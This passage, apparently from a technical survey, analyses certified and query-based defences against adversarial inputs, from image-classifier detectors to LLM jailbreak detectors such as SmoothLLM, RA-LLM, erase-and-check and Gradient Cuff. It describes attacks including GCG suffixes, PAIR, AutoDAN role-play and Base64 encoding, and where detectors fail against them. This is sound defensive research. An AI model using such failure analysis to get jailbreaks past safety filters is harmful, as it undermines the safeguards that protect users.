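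R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Length means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with black as 0 and white as 1. A change of length 1 could turn one pixel from black to white or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 levels each. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.64.

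The proof is based on the classifier that the attacker's change would affect most. Altering the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and this worst-case classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. Even for that classifier, a change of length s can lower the top class's probability only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ). In the example, a change of length 0.5 can lower it from 0.9 to no less than 0.61. Since 0.61 is above one half, a majority vote over enough noisy copies still finds the right class, however much the attacker knows about the classifier.

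The difficulty is that p_A has to come from samples. Even if all n noisy copies receive the same class, the defender can only conclude with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n). That limits the radius:

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Largest radius certified |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003σ |
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

Ten copies prove almost nothing. Beyond 100 copies, each tenfold increase in cost adds less than σ to the radius.

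Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies to certify each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. They certified the correct class for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3. Predicting a class without certifying a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The predictor abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An operator could therefore certify a sample of images in advance and use fewer copies in deployment. However, an attacker can cause abstentions by pushing the top two classes towards a tie.

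### SmoothLLM's guarantee

Robey and colleagues adapted smoothing to prompts with an optimised suffix. They replace the limit on the size of the attacker's change with an assumption that the attack is fragile. A suffix is k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of its characters change, and works otherwise. The chance p that one altered copy defeats the attack is then the chance that random changes alter at least k characters of the suffix. With N copies and ties going to the defender, the defence succeeds with probability

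Σ C(N, t) · p^t · (1 − p)^(N − t), for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

Robey and colleagues' Llama 2 prompts averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. If k = 8, changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of which fall in the suffix on average. This gives p ≈ 0.78, and ten copies succeed 99% of the time. Changing 5% alters eight characters, all of which would have to fall in the suffix, so p is below 1% and ten copies almost never succeed. Under this assumption, the strength of the disturbance can matter far more than the number of queries.

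The guarantee does not cover a suffix that survives more changes than assumed, which is what an adaptive attacker would look for. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) argue that even for existing attacks the assumption "rarely holds in practice". They changed increasing numbers of characters in GCG and PAIR prompts and found that the attack success rate decayed roughly exponentially instead of dropping to zero. One of their fitted curves for Llama 2 gives a success rate of 9.7% after ten changes and levels off at about 4.3%.

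Kumarappan and Mehrotra propose a weaker assumption, under which a copy with at least k changes in the suffix still has a chance of up to ε of producing a jailbreak. The chance that a copy does not produce a jailbreak, p, is then at least (1 − ε) times the chance of k or more changes in the suffix. In their worked example, the target is a 95% success rate for the defence. The prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and the defence changes 24 characters. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, they suggest ten copies, but their formula gives p of about 0.93, so the defence would succeed more than 99% of the time with only two.

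That result looks too good, probably because of how they estimate ε. The definition applies to each suffix separately, but the estimate is an average over many suffixes. If 5% of suffixes survive every change and the other 95% survive none, the average is 5%, but no number of copies can stop more than 95% of attacks. A fitted curve that levels off above zero is consistent with this kind of mixture but doesn't prove it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the effects of different changes may not be independent. They also exclude attackers who adjust the suffix in response to the altered copies, so the guarantee is closer to a summary of measured attacks than to Cohen and colleagues' proof.

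### Tramèr's reduction

The reduction that Tramèr proved applies to detectors of any design, however many queries they make. It uses a detector robust to changes of size ε to build a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. When the detector rejects an image, the classifier searches around that image for one that the detector accepts.

An attacker can fool the classifier on an image only if the detector also fails on that image at the larger distance, so the classifier can't fail on more images than the detector does. By the same logic, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

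The search makes the classifier impractical. If each pixel in a small image of 28 by 28 pixels can stay the same, rise by one step or fall by one step, there are about 10^374 candidates, and checking each one means running the detector. The images a neural network accepts don't form a simple shape that would let an algorithm rule out most candidates at once. The proof needs a search that always finds an accepted image if one exists, whereas a heuristic search might find one quickly but could also miss it.

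The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a practical detector that is more robust than any practical classifier. Such a detector would give us a robust classifier with no further training data, but that classifier would need enormous computation for each image. Tramèr doubts that computation alone can achieve this robustness. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but the best result he cites for new images is about 79% at a small perturbation size. More computation during training wouldn't obviously close that gap, and the constructed classifier can use its extra computation only after training.

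One claim that Tramèr checked came from Miller and colleagues, whose 2019 results imply 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of length up to 2.9. The reduction implies that an inefficient classifier could reach 75% at a length of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 claims came from fixed attack sets, but adaptive tests can also be too weak. Raghuram and colleagues tested a digit detector in 2021 against adaptive changes of length up to 8.9. That is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so a strong enough attack could replace one genuine digit with another.

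Certified results fit the theorem closely. One classifier had 39% certified accuracy for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. The theorem therefore implies an inefficient detector with the same certified accuracy at 8/255, and a practical certified detector reached 37%. Tramèr considers the reduction less informative for certified results, because extra computation can plausibly produce better certificates, as it does in randomised smoothing.

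The reduction leaves open the possibility that a detector may become more robust by making many queries, since these are extra computation after training and the theorem doesn't prove that such computation is useless. But very high robustness from a few dozen queries would also be a major discovery about classification, so the evidence for it should be equally strong. Tramèr also leaves open whether randomness at test time can make a model more robust. His proof doesn't cover adversarial patches, which alter one region of an image as much as the attacker likes, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

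## Experiments on image classifiers

Researchers have tested detectors on image classifiers for longer than on any other kind of model. Most of this work dates from 2017 to 2020, and later attacks defeated most of the detectors. The work is still useful here because the detectors used anywhere from zero to dozens of extra queries, and because other researchers attacked them with full knowledge of how they worked. Two papers from October 2026 add more recent results.

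### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They first ran a fixed attack, then an adaptive one with white-box access to both the classifier and the detector. They measured the average length of the change to the image that the attacker needed, with no upper limit. By this measure, a good detector forces the attacker to make larger changes.

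The table gives results for five of the detectors on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Without a detector, the attack needed an average change of length 2.05.

| Detector | Passes of the classifier | Fixed attack stopped | Change needed by the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | 1 | 98.5% | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | 1, plus the second network | 98% | 2.31 |
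| Kernel density | 1, plus a comparison with training images | yes, no rate given | 3.81 |
| Blurring | 1, on a blurred copy | 80% | no increase |
| Dropout | 30 | 75% | 3.68 |

Only the dropout detector, by Feinman and colleagues, queries the model many times. It runs each image through the network 30 times, using dropout to switch off a random selection of units on each pass. The output should stay much the same for a genuine image but vary for an adversarial one, so the detector flags an image if the variance is too high.

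This detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. Their second attack, which used a better objective, succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust.

On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the dropout detector was the best of the ten. It caught 95% of images from the fixed attack. The adaptive attack needed changes about five times as large as without a detector, but a person still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner call dropout the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken". They also call its figure on MNIST the largest of any defence they tested, but their result for kernel density is slightly larger.

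Kernel density makes no extra queries. It checks whether an image's features, taken from the network's last hidden layer, resemble those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against the fixed attack, because 80% of the adversarial images scored as more typical than the originals. On the same dataset, the extra-class detector and the separate detection network caught 70% of attacks only at a 40% false-alarm rate. Another of the ten, which attaches a detection network to the classifier's inner layers, caught 81% at a 28% false-alarm rate.

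### Feature squeezing, noisy logits and counted steps

Three later detectors rely on extra queries. Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi published in 2018, compares the classifier's output on an image with its output on a few simplified copies. For example, one copy might use fewer colour levels and another might replace each pixel with the median of its neighbours. The detector flags the image if the outputs differ greatly. Each copy requires one query.

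Kaul and colleagues re-implemented feature squeezing with a single smoothed copy and a threshold that allowed false alarms on 20% of training images. On CIFAR-10, it detected 98.2% of images from Square, a black-box attack, and 93.2% from Carlini and Wagner's attack. It detected only 69.9% from PGD, a standard attack that takes repeated small gradient steps, and 28.5% from an attack that adds the same pattern to every image, which is 8.5 percentage points above the false-alarm rate on training images.

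All of those attacks were fixed. The 2017 blurring detector suggests what an adaptive attacker could do. Blurring an image is equivalent to adding a layer to the network, so an attacker who knows the filter can attack the combined network directly. In Carlini and Wagner's test, this took no larger a change to the image than attacking the network without the blur. Feature squeezing is harder to fool because the outputs on the original image and its simplified copies have to agree, but its simplifications are also fixed and predictable.

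*The Odds are Odd*, by Roth and colleagues (2019), describes a test that adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages the effect on the logits. If an image is adversarial, noise tends to shift the logits back towards the true class. The detector flags the image if the average shift is unlike those it has recorded for genuine images. Each noisy copy requires a query, so the test needs far more queries than feature squeezing.

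The third detector comes from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (2019), by Hu and colleagues (a different Hu from the Gradient Cuff paper). A genuine image usually keeps its label under random noise but loses it after a few well-aimed gradient steps. The detector checks both properties, counting the steps needed to change the label. An attacker who pushes an image deep into the wrong class to survive the noise should make the label harder to change. Each step needs a forward pass and a backward pass to compute the gradient, so the number of queries understates the computation required.

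### Thirteen defences in 2020

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated all thirteen defences they attacked, including the Roth and Hu detectors. They had white-box access, which every defence was claimed to withstand, and used only the type of perturbation against which each was claimed to be robust. Most of the defences gave no protection, with accuracy under attack falling to that of a baseline model.

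These failures came from poor adaptive tests. A lack of such tests might explain the failures of 2017, when almost no designers of new defences ran them, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without refitting it to their own. Some attacks also optimised a quantity that didn't track success, so they could fail even with perfect optimisation. Tramèr and colleagues list both the Roth and Hu detectors as examples of defences whose evaluation needed a better objective. Their own attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers.

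Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences from leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random, but they reported every defence they had selected. They shared their results with the designers. One group didn't reply, and all the others accepted that the attacks worked. The paper concludes only that none of the underlying ideas had yet passed a strong test, not that the ideas are worthless.

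These results give little support to the idea that more passes make a detector robust. The Roth and Hu detectors made many queries and still failed. The 30-pass dropout detector did better than the others on CIFAR-10, but probably not because of the number of passes, since Carlini and Wagner found that any number above 20 worked about equally well. They think the randomness helped, because the attacker couldn't predict which units dropout would switch off. The attacker had to find an image that fooled nearly every version of the network, which is about as hard as fooling a network whose weights are unknown.

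Neither evaluation repeated the adaptive attack with different numbers of passes, which would settle whether the number of passes affects robustness. Comparing the detectors' query counts can't settle this, because the detectors differed in too many other ways.

### Prime quantization, October 2026

Kaul and colleagues' detector compares an image's neighbours in two spaces, the classifier's feature space and a space of rounded images. It rounds each pixel value to a nearby prime number, up or down according to a secret bit. A small attack should move the image far in the feature space but much less in the rounded space. The detector computes six features from this mismatch, and a separate classifier, trained on labelled examples, uses them to decide whether the image is adversarial.

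They compared its cost with that of six other detectors on CIFAR-10. The table reports accuracy on a mix of PGD and benign images, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Detector | Seconds per image | Graphics memory (GB) | Main memory (GB) | Accuracy on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0.005 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 74.4% |
| MagNet | 0.012 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 81.9% |
| MetaDetect | 0.105 | 0.00 | 3.30 | 46.3% |
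| Multiple Perturbation Detector | 0.115 | 11.80 | 0.20 | 97.5% |
| Prime quantization | 0.120 | 2.04 | 0.62 | 97.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.141 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 91.7% |
| Be Your Own Neighborhood | 0.152 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 69.5% |

Prime quantization runs the network only once but takes 24 times as long as feature squeezing, which runs it twice. It presumably spends most of that time comparing neighbourhoods. The closest competing method matches prime quantization on speed and PGD accuracy but uses nearly six times as much graphics memory.

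The accuracy comparison isn't entirely fair to feature squeezing, which can't score above 90% even if it catches every attack, because its false-alarm rate is 20% and half the images are benign. Prime quantization seems sensitive to the number of local neighbours. Its accuracy was 97.9% with eight, 86.2% with ten and 92.6% with twelve, and the main results use eight.

In the adaptive test, the attacker knew everything except the secret bits and averaged over guesses at them. Detection fell but remained high, at between 84% and 90% across three datasets. However, the attacker was trying to change the image's label while keeping its features close to those of the original, and these goals conflict because the classifier computes the label from those features. Tramèr and colleagues had found it effective to imitate the features of a genuine image from another class, which avoids this conflict.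 A test using that approach would be more informative, as would one in which the attacker has learned the secret bits.

The title of the paper promises "provable" detection, but the proofs cover less than the working detector. They concern the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which measures how differently two sets of points are spaced. For a clean image with K neighbours, the squared distance between the two neighbourhoods is at most

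4(1 − 1/K)(U₁ + U₂)²

where U₁ and U₂ are limits on the radius of each neighbourhood. For an adversarial image it is at least

2θ(1 − θ)(γ − D)²

or zero if γ is smaller than D. Here γ is the gap between a near group and a far group of neighbours in the feature space, θ is the share of neighbours in the far group, and D is the width of the neighbourhood in the rounded space. Both bounds hold with high probability under stated assumptions.

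With K = 8 and θ = 1/2, the most favourable value, the adversarial bound exceeds the clean one only if γ − D is more than about 2.6 times U₁ + U₂. If an attack produces a smaller gap, these bounds don't guarantee that its images score higher than clean ones. The proofs also apply only to local neighbourhoods, while three of the six features describe global ones. Nor do the proofs cover the trained classifier that makes the decision. The high detection rates are therefore experimental results, as they were for the older detectors.

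### Lipschitz margins, October 2026

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define certified detection in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. A detector is certified at budget ε if it flags every image that is within distance ε of a clean image but receives a different label. The definition doesn't limit false alarms, so a detector that rejects everything would qualify. A certified detector's usefulness therefore depends mainly on its false-alarm rate.

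Their method uses the margin q, the difference between the highest logit and the second highest. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the logits can change: moving the image a distance s moves the logits by at most L·s. The certified detector flags an image z if

q(z) < √2 · L · ε

An image that passes this test has a margin so large that no change within ε can alter its label. If an adversarial image passed, its clean original would have the same label, because the original is within ε of it. But then the image wouldn't be adversarial, so no adversarial image can pass.

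This takes only one pass and no extra queries, and it holds however much the attacker knows. L is difficult to find, so Zhang and colleagues use SortNet, a network whose design fixes it at 1. On CIFAR-10, the detector raised false alarms on 10.5% of clean images at a budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0. In their discussion, they give the certified detector's rate at 0.5 as 35–41%, but in their results they report those figures for two approximate versions.

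For ordinary classifiers, any known L is far too large to be useful, so the approximate versions estimate it separately for each image. The simpler one takes up to ten gradient steps away from the image z, staying within ε, and arrives at a second image z′. It then estimates L as

L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 · ε)

where q(z′) is measured for the original label and becomes negative if the label has changed. The detector flags the image if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ · ε. Substituting L′ into this test gives q(z) + q(z′) ≤ q(z) − q(z′), which simplifies to q(z′) ≤ 0. In other words, the detector attacks the image itself and flags it if the label changes. This is close to the Hu detector's step count, and it resembles the neighbourhood search in Tramèr's reduction, with ten steps in place of an exhaustive search.

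A ten-step search can miss a label change that an exhaustive search would find. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign images whose label the search can change, so it rises with the budget. The table shows this increase for the simpler version, along with its detection rate against a white-box adaptive attack designed to maximize the margin for the wrong class.

| Dataset and budget | Labels changed by the attack | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
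|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.05 | 11.4% | 100% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 26.1% | 100% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.3 | 80.7% | 100% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 98.5% | 100% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet, 0.1 | 14.1% | 87.4% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet, 0.3 | 33.6% | 91.6% | 24.6% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 46.6% | 94.0% | 34.4% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 70.3% | 98.8% | 54.8% |

False alarms are tolerable only at budgets where the attack rarely works. On an ImageNet photograph of the usual 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 0.1 allows the attacker to alter only about 650 of the 150,000 colour values by one level each. The 100% detection rate on CIFAR-10 at 0.5 is of little use because the detector also rejects 93% of benign images. The adaptive attack targeted only the margin, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who tried to make the ten-step search fail instead.

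Detection improves considerably when the classifier is more robust. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the second approximate version's false-alarm rate at a budget of 0.5 fell from 93.6% to 32.2%, and this version still caught over 99% of the adversarial inputs from a fixed attack.

Zhang and colleagues also report what share of attacks the approximate detectors both reject and formally certify. For the second version on ImageNet, the share was 63% to 80% under a fixed attack but 12% to 33% under the adaptive one. A more thorough estimate of L raised the adaptive figures above 92%, but took 1.8 times as long and caused more false alarms. Checking whether the certificate applies requires the clean original, which an operator doesn't have, so the operator can't tell which rejections carry a guarantee. With SortNet, all rejections carry one.

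On ImageNet, the simpler version took 0.19 seconds per image, and the other, which adds ten more gradient steps, took 0.42. A detector based on randomised smoothing took 3.76 seconds with 576 noisy copies. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the simpler version's ten gradient steps are equivalent to about 30 forward passes. That is about a nineteenth of the smoothing detector's work, close to the measured 20-fold difference in time. As with other detectors that can stop early, an ordinary image whose label doesn't change needs all ten steps.

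### From small image changes to other inputs

Success is easier to define in tests on images than in tests on prompts, because anyone can check whether the label changed and measure the size of the perturbation. A single successful attack within the stated limit therefore disproves a claim of certified detection. This clear standard allowed researchers to show that fixed attack sets, and even the designers' own adaptive tests, can badly overstate robustness. Designers of text detectors may well make the same mistakes.

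Detection rates don't carry over to other domains, and often not even between image datasets. One of the ten detectors from 2017 worked on MNIST by checking for unusual patterns in the statistical components of an image. Carlini and Wagner traced its success to the blank border around each digit. Border pixels are almost always zero in genuine images, and the attack had changed some of them. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, this difference between genuine and adversarial images disappeared. A detector of jailbreak prompts could similarly depend on a quirk of the prompts in its test set.

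Certificates are even harder to transfer. Zhang and colleagues say that their certificate needs a score with a margin and a limit on the size of the perturbation, and jailbreak prompts have no agreed limit. Kaul and colleagues tested their detector on images given to two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and a Qwen model, and it was between 83% and 91% accurate. But those attacks altered pixels, so the results don't show whether the detector would catch a harmful request written in words.

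An attacker can adjust pixels smoothly by following a gradient but has to replace whole tokens in text, which makes the search for an adversarial input harder. The failure of many image detectors therefore does not prove that text detectors must fail, but a failed adaptive attack on a text detector is also weaker evidence that the detector is robust.

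## Language-model detectors that query many times

Most detectors that query a chat model many times make altered copies of the prompt, run the target model on each, and count how many it refuses or judges harmful. The designs from 2023 alter the text of the prompt, while two later ones alter its token embeddings. Researchers mostly measured detection on fixed sets of attacks.

### Changing characters and deleting tokens

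SmoothLLM changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy of a prompt. It can replace scattered characters with random ones, insert random characters after scattered ones, or overwrite one continuous stretch. The changes can fall anywhere, since the defender doesn't know whether the prompt contains an attack suffix. Before the majority vote, a separate program judges whether each reply is a jailbreak.

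Robey and colleagues report attack success rates instead of detection rates because the user always gets a reply. The table shows these rates for GCG suffixes, with 10% of characters changed and two copies of each prompt. Using two copies takes one more query than running an undefended model.

| Model | Undefended | Insertions | Swaps | One stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
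| Llama 2 | 52.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

With swaps and more than six copies, attack success fell below 1% on both models. That is hard to reconcile with the 13.9% success rate against two copies on Vicuna. Under the published rule, an attack gets past two copies only if both produce a jailbreak, which implies that it works on a single copy about 37% of the time. At that rate, it would work on six or more of ten copies for about 12% of prompts. The lower figure may come from stronger disturbances, or ties may have been handled differently in the two-copy test. The fall from 13.9% to below 1% therefore may not measure the effect of extra copies alone.

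The judge program also affects the results. With four copies or fewer, changing 20% of the characters sometimes let more attacks succeed than changing fewer did. Robey and colleagues found that the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges count such a reply as a jailbreak.

SmoothLLM was less effective against readable attacks. It cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4. It also makes ordinary answers worse, because the model is answering a damaged prompt. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a version that reduces this loss by rewriting the prompt without changing its meaning.

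RA-LLM avoids the loss by using the altered copies only for the check. It first runs the original prompt and rejects it if the model refuses. Otherwise it runs 20 copies of the prompt, each with 30% of its tokens deleted, and flags the prompt if four of the replies contain a phrase such as "I'm sorry". If the prompt passes, the user receives the reply to the original prompt.

Cao and colleagues explain that they didn't flag a prompt after a single refusal because deleting a word can turn "Do you like apples?" into "Do you apples?", which the model may say it can't answer. The table shows how the detector changed attack success on two seven-billion-parameter models.

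| Attack | Vicuna | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.7% → 10.7% | 96.0% → 6.7% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 98.7% → 12.0% | 94.7% → 9.3% |
| TAP | 98.0% → 16.0% | 98.0% → 12.7% |
| AutoDAN | 90.7% → 42.0% | 98.7% → 16.7% |

The share of benign questions that the models answered fell from 99.3% to 98.7% on Vicuna and from 95.3% to 92.0% on Guanaco. Requiring seven refusals instead of four removed the loss on Vicuna but let 15.3% of GCG attacks succeed. Cao and colleagues report that with 10 or 15 copies, attack success stayed relatively low and the model still answered almost all benign questions, which suggests that the last ten copies add little.

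They also prove a guarantee, but it covers very little at these settings. It applies only if the model's refusal rate on partly deleted copies of the bare request exceeds the 20% threshold plus the chance that a copy keeps at least one of the attacker's tokens. For a single added token, that chance is 70%, so the model has to refuse more than 90% of the copies. For two added tokens, the required rate is above 100%, which is impossible. The results against GCG suffixes, usually about 20 tokens long, are therefore only experimental.

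### Erasing tokens in order

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes erase-and-check, a detector that erases tokens systematically instead of at random. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt and then on versions with some tokens erased, and flags the prompt if the filter classifies any of them as harmful. The filter can be a chat model instructed to classify text, including the target model itself, or a separate classifier.

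Suppose an attacker adds a 15-token suffix to a harmful request, and the detector erases up to 20 tokens from the end, one at a time. After 15 erasures, only the original request remains. If the filter classifies that request as harmful, the detector flags the prompt, whatever the suffix was. The detection rate for suffixes of up to 20 tokens therefore can't be lower than the filter's detection rate for plain harmful requests. The filter's rate was 92% with Llama 2 and 100% with DistilBERT, a small language model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task.

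The guarantee requires the original request to be intact somewhere in the prompt, so it doesn't cover attacks such as PAIR that rewrite the request. It also requires many more checks when the attacker can add tokens in more places. The table gives the number of checks for a 40-token prompt.

| Additions covered | Checks |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 611 |
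| Up to 3 tokens scattered anywhere | 10,701 |

Kumar and colleagues also tested variants that make fewer queries but lack the guarantee. They adapted GCG to fool the DistilBERT filter but not to survive erasures. With no erasures, the filter missed every prompt with a 20-token suffix. Checking a random 30% of the erased versions, six plus the prompt itself, raised the detection rate above 90%. Six random versions include the one with exactly 20 tokens erased only 30% of the time. Most detections must therefore have come from versions that still contained part of the suffix, so erasing part of a suffix usually works as well as erasing all of it.

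Another version repeatedly erases the token whose removal most raises the filter's harmfulness score. With nine rounds, it detected more than 94% of attacks and raised false alarms on fewer than 4% of safe prompts. But each round tries erasing every remaining token, so nine rounds on a 40-token prompt take about 325 checks.

A rule that flags a prompt if any one of this many checks flags it needs a very accurate filter. When Kumar and colleagues tested suffix erasure, Llama 2 raised false alarms on about 3% of safe prompts. Hu and colleagues tested the version that erases a block anywhere in the prompt, using the target model as the filter and a limit of 110 checks. On Llama 2, it flagged 98.8% of benign prompts but only 86.5% of attacks. On Vicuna, it flagged 86.2% of benign prompts.

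If the checks were independent, a false-alarm rate of only about 4% per check on Llama 2 and 1.8% on Vicuna would produce these results. But the number of checks explains only part of the difference between the two tests. A false-alarm rate of 3% over 21 checks is about 0.15% per check, which would give about 15% over 110 checks. The filter must also have made more mistakes per check in Hu and colleagues' test.

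The prompts probably contributed to this, since Kumar and colleagues used safe prompts written by ChatGPT, while Hu and colleagues used prompts from real users. Erasing words from the middle of a prompt also leaves stranger text than shortening it. Kumar and colleagues' filter treats a text as harmful unless Llama 2's reply contains a phrase such as "Not harmful", so a confused reply counts as a detection. It isn't clear whether Hu and colleagues kept that rule.

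Training the filter on fragments can reduce the problem. Kumar and colleagues added partly erased safe prompts to DistilBERT's training data, and the filter still passed 98.3% of safe prompts when erasing blocks of up to 30 tokens. The test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, so the filter may do worse on other users' prompts.

### How Gradient Cuff works

Gradient Cuff's first stage rejects a prompt if more than half of N replies contain a refusal phrase such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". The second stage makes P altered versions of the prompt, each by adding one random vector to all the token embeddings. It collects N replies to each version and estimates how steeply the refusal loss changes. The full check takes q = N(P + 1) queries, or 110 when N = P = 10.

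Hu and colleagues use both stages because the model tends to refuse attack prompts more often than benign ones, which means a lower refusal loss, and because the slope of that loss tends to be steeper around attack prompts.

Adding the same vector to every token embedding in a prompt moves the average of those embeddings by exactly that vector. This average is a single point in the embedding space, so the detector can measure the slope there in the same way for prompts of any length.

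Hu and colleagues took prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chat models, and removed the toxic and incomplete ones. They kept 100 for testing and used the rest to set the threshold. The false-alarm ceiling applies to both stages together, so each false alarm in the first stage reduces the number allowed in the second.

### What the 110 queries gain

Hu and colleagues disguised 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, with six attacks. Four were GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP. The other two were Base64, which encodes the request as a string of letters and digits, and translation into German, French, Swedish or Chinese. The table gives average refusal rates across the six attacks, with false-alarm rates in brackets. Gradient Cuff's false-alarm rate was capped at 5%.

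| Detector | Most queries | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 1 | 73.2% (5.2%) | 40.1% (5.8%) |
| SmoothLLM | 110 | 76.3% (0.4%) | 41.3% (0%) |
| Gradient Cuff, first stage only | 10 | 69.8% (1.2%) | 29.6% (0.8%) |
| Gradient Cuff | 110 | 88.3% (2.2%) | 74.3% (3.4%) |

These rates include prompts that passed the detector but that the model then refused by itself. Vicuna refused 23.3% of attack prompts without a detector. Gradient Cuff raised this to 74.3%, so it stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

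On Vicuna, most of the increase in refusals came from altering the prompt rather than repeating it. Asking for ten replies to the unaltered prompt raised the refusal rate only about six percentage points above the model's own. The 100 queries on altered versions then added 45 points, while the false-alarm rate rose by 2.6 points. With the false-alarm ceiling at 1%, these queries still added 24 points, with almost no increase in false alarms.

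The benefit varied widely between attacks. On Vicuna, the refusal rate was 100% for Base64 prompts and 89.2% for GCG, but only 57.0% for TAP and 49.2% for AutoDAN. On Llama 2, the lowest rate was 77.0%, for PAIR. RA-LLM was also least effective against AutoDAN on both models it was tested with. AutoDAN prompts can wrap the request in a long role-play, and a small change to the prompt may leave most of the role-play intact.

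A second model can sometimes detect attacks as well with far fewer calls. Llama Guard 2 scored 77.3% on Vicuna's attack prompts with a 4% false-alarm rate, slightly better than Gradient Cuff's 74.3% at 3.4%. On Llama 2's prompts it scored 76.0%, well below Gradient Cuff's 88.3%, mostly because it caught only 4% of the Base64 prompts.

### More directions or more samples

Gradient Cuff can use a larger query budget to try more random directions, which raises P, or to sample more replies at each point, which raises N. Hu and colleagues compared the two options by starting from N = 5 and P = 1 and raising the total from 10 queries to 40, with the false-alarm rate capped at 10%.

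| Total queries | Adding directions | Adding samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | N = 5, P = 1 | N = 5, P = 1 |
| 20 | N = 5, P = 3 | N = 10, P = 1 |
| 30 | N = 5, P = 5 | N = 15, P = 1 |
| 40 | N = 5, P = 7 | N = 20, P = 1 |

Using 30 extra queries to add directions raised the average refusal rate by 13.7 percentage points, or about half a point per query. Using them to add samples raised it by 2.6 points, or less than a tenth of a point per query.

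A likely reason is that with P = 1 the detector tests only one perturbed version of each prompt. If that version still produces a jailbreak, sampling more replies to it only confirms this. Adding another direction gives the detector another chance to find a version that the model refuses.

The same reasoning suggests reducing N below 5 and using the saved queries for still more directions. The sweep didn't include such settings, so it doesn't show which balance is best. Very few samples would also make each refusal rate noisier.

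### Gradient Cuff and SmoothLLM with equal budgets

Hu and colleagues also compared Gradient Cuff and SmoothLLM at equal budgets, from 20 to 110 queries. This time they fixed N at 10 and varied P from 1 to 10. Both methods refused more attack prompts as the budget rose, and Gradient Cuff refused many more than SmoothLLM at budgets above 20 queries. At 110 queries, its refusal rate was 1.16 times SmoothLLM's on Llama 2 and 1.80 times on Vicuna. The two methods used similar amounts of time and memory on Vicuna.

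On Vicuna, SmoothLLM, with 110 queries, had almost the same average refusal rate as the perplexity filter, which took about a tenth of the time. But they caught different attacks. The filter caught every GCG prompt but only 43% of Base64 prompts, while SmoothLLM caught 56% of GCG prompts and 91% of Base64 prompts.

Even with the same number of queries, two differences probably favour Gradient Cuff. It was allowed a 5% false-alarm rate, while SmoothLLM's rate stayed near zero at every budget. SmoothLLM also let a jailbreak through when a simple majority of copies produced one. Requiring a larger majority would probably have stopped more attacks but caused some false alarms.

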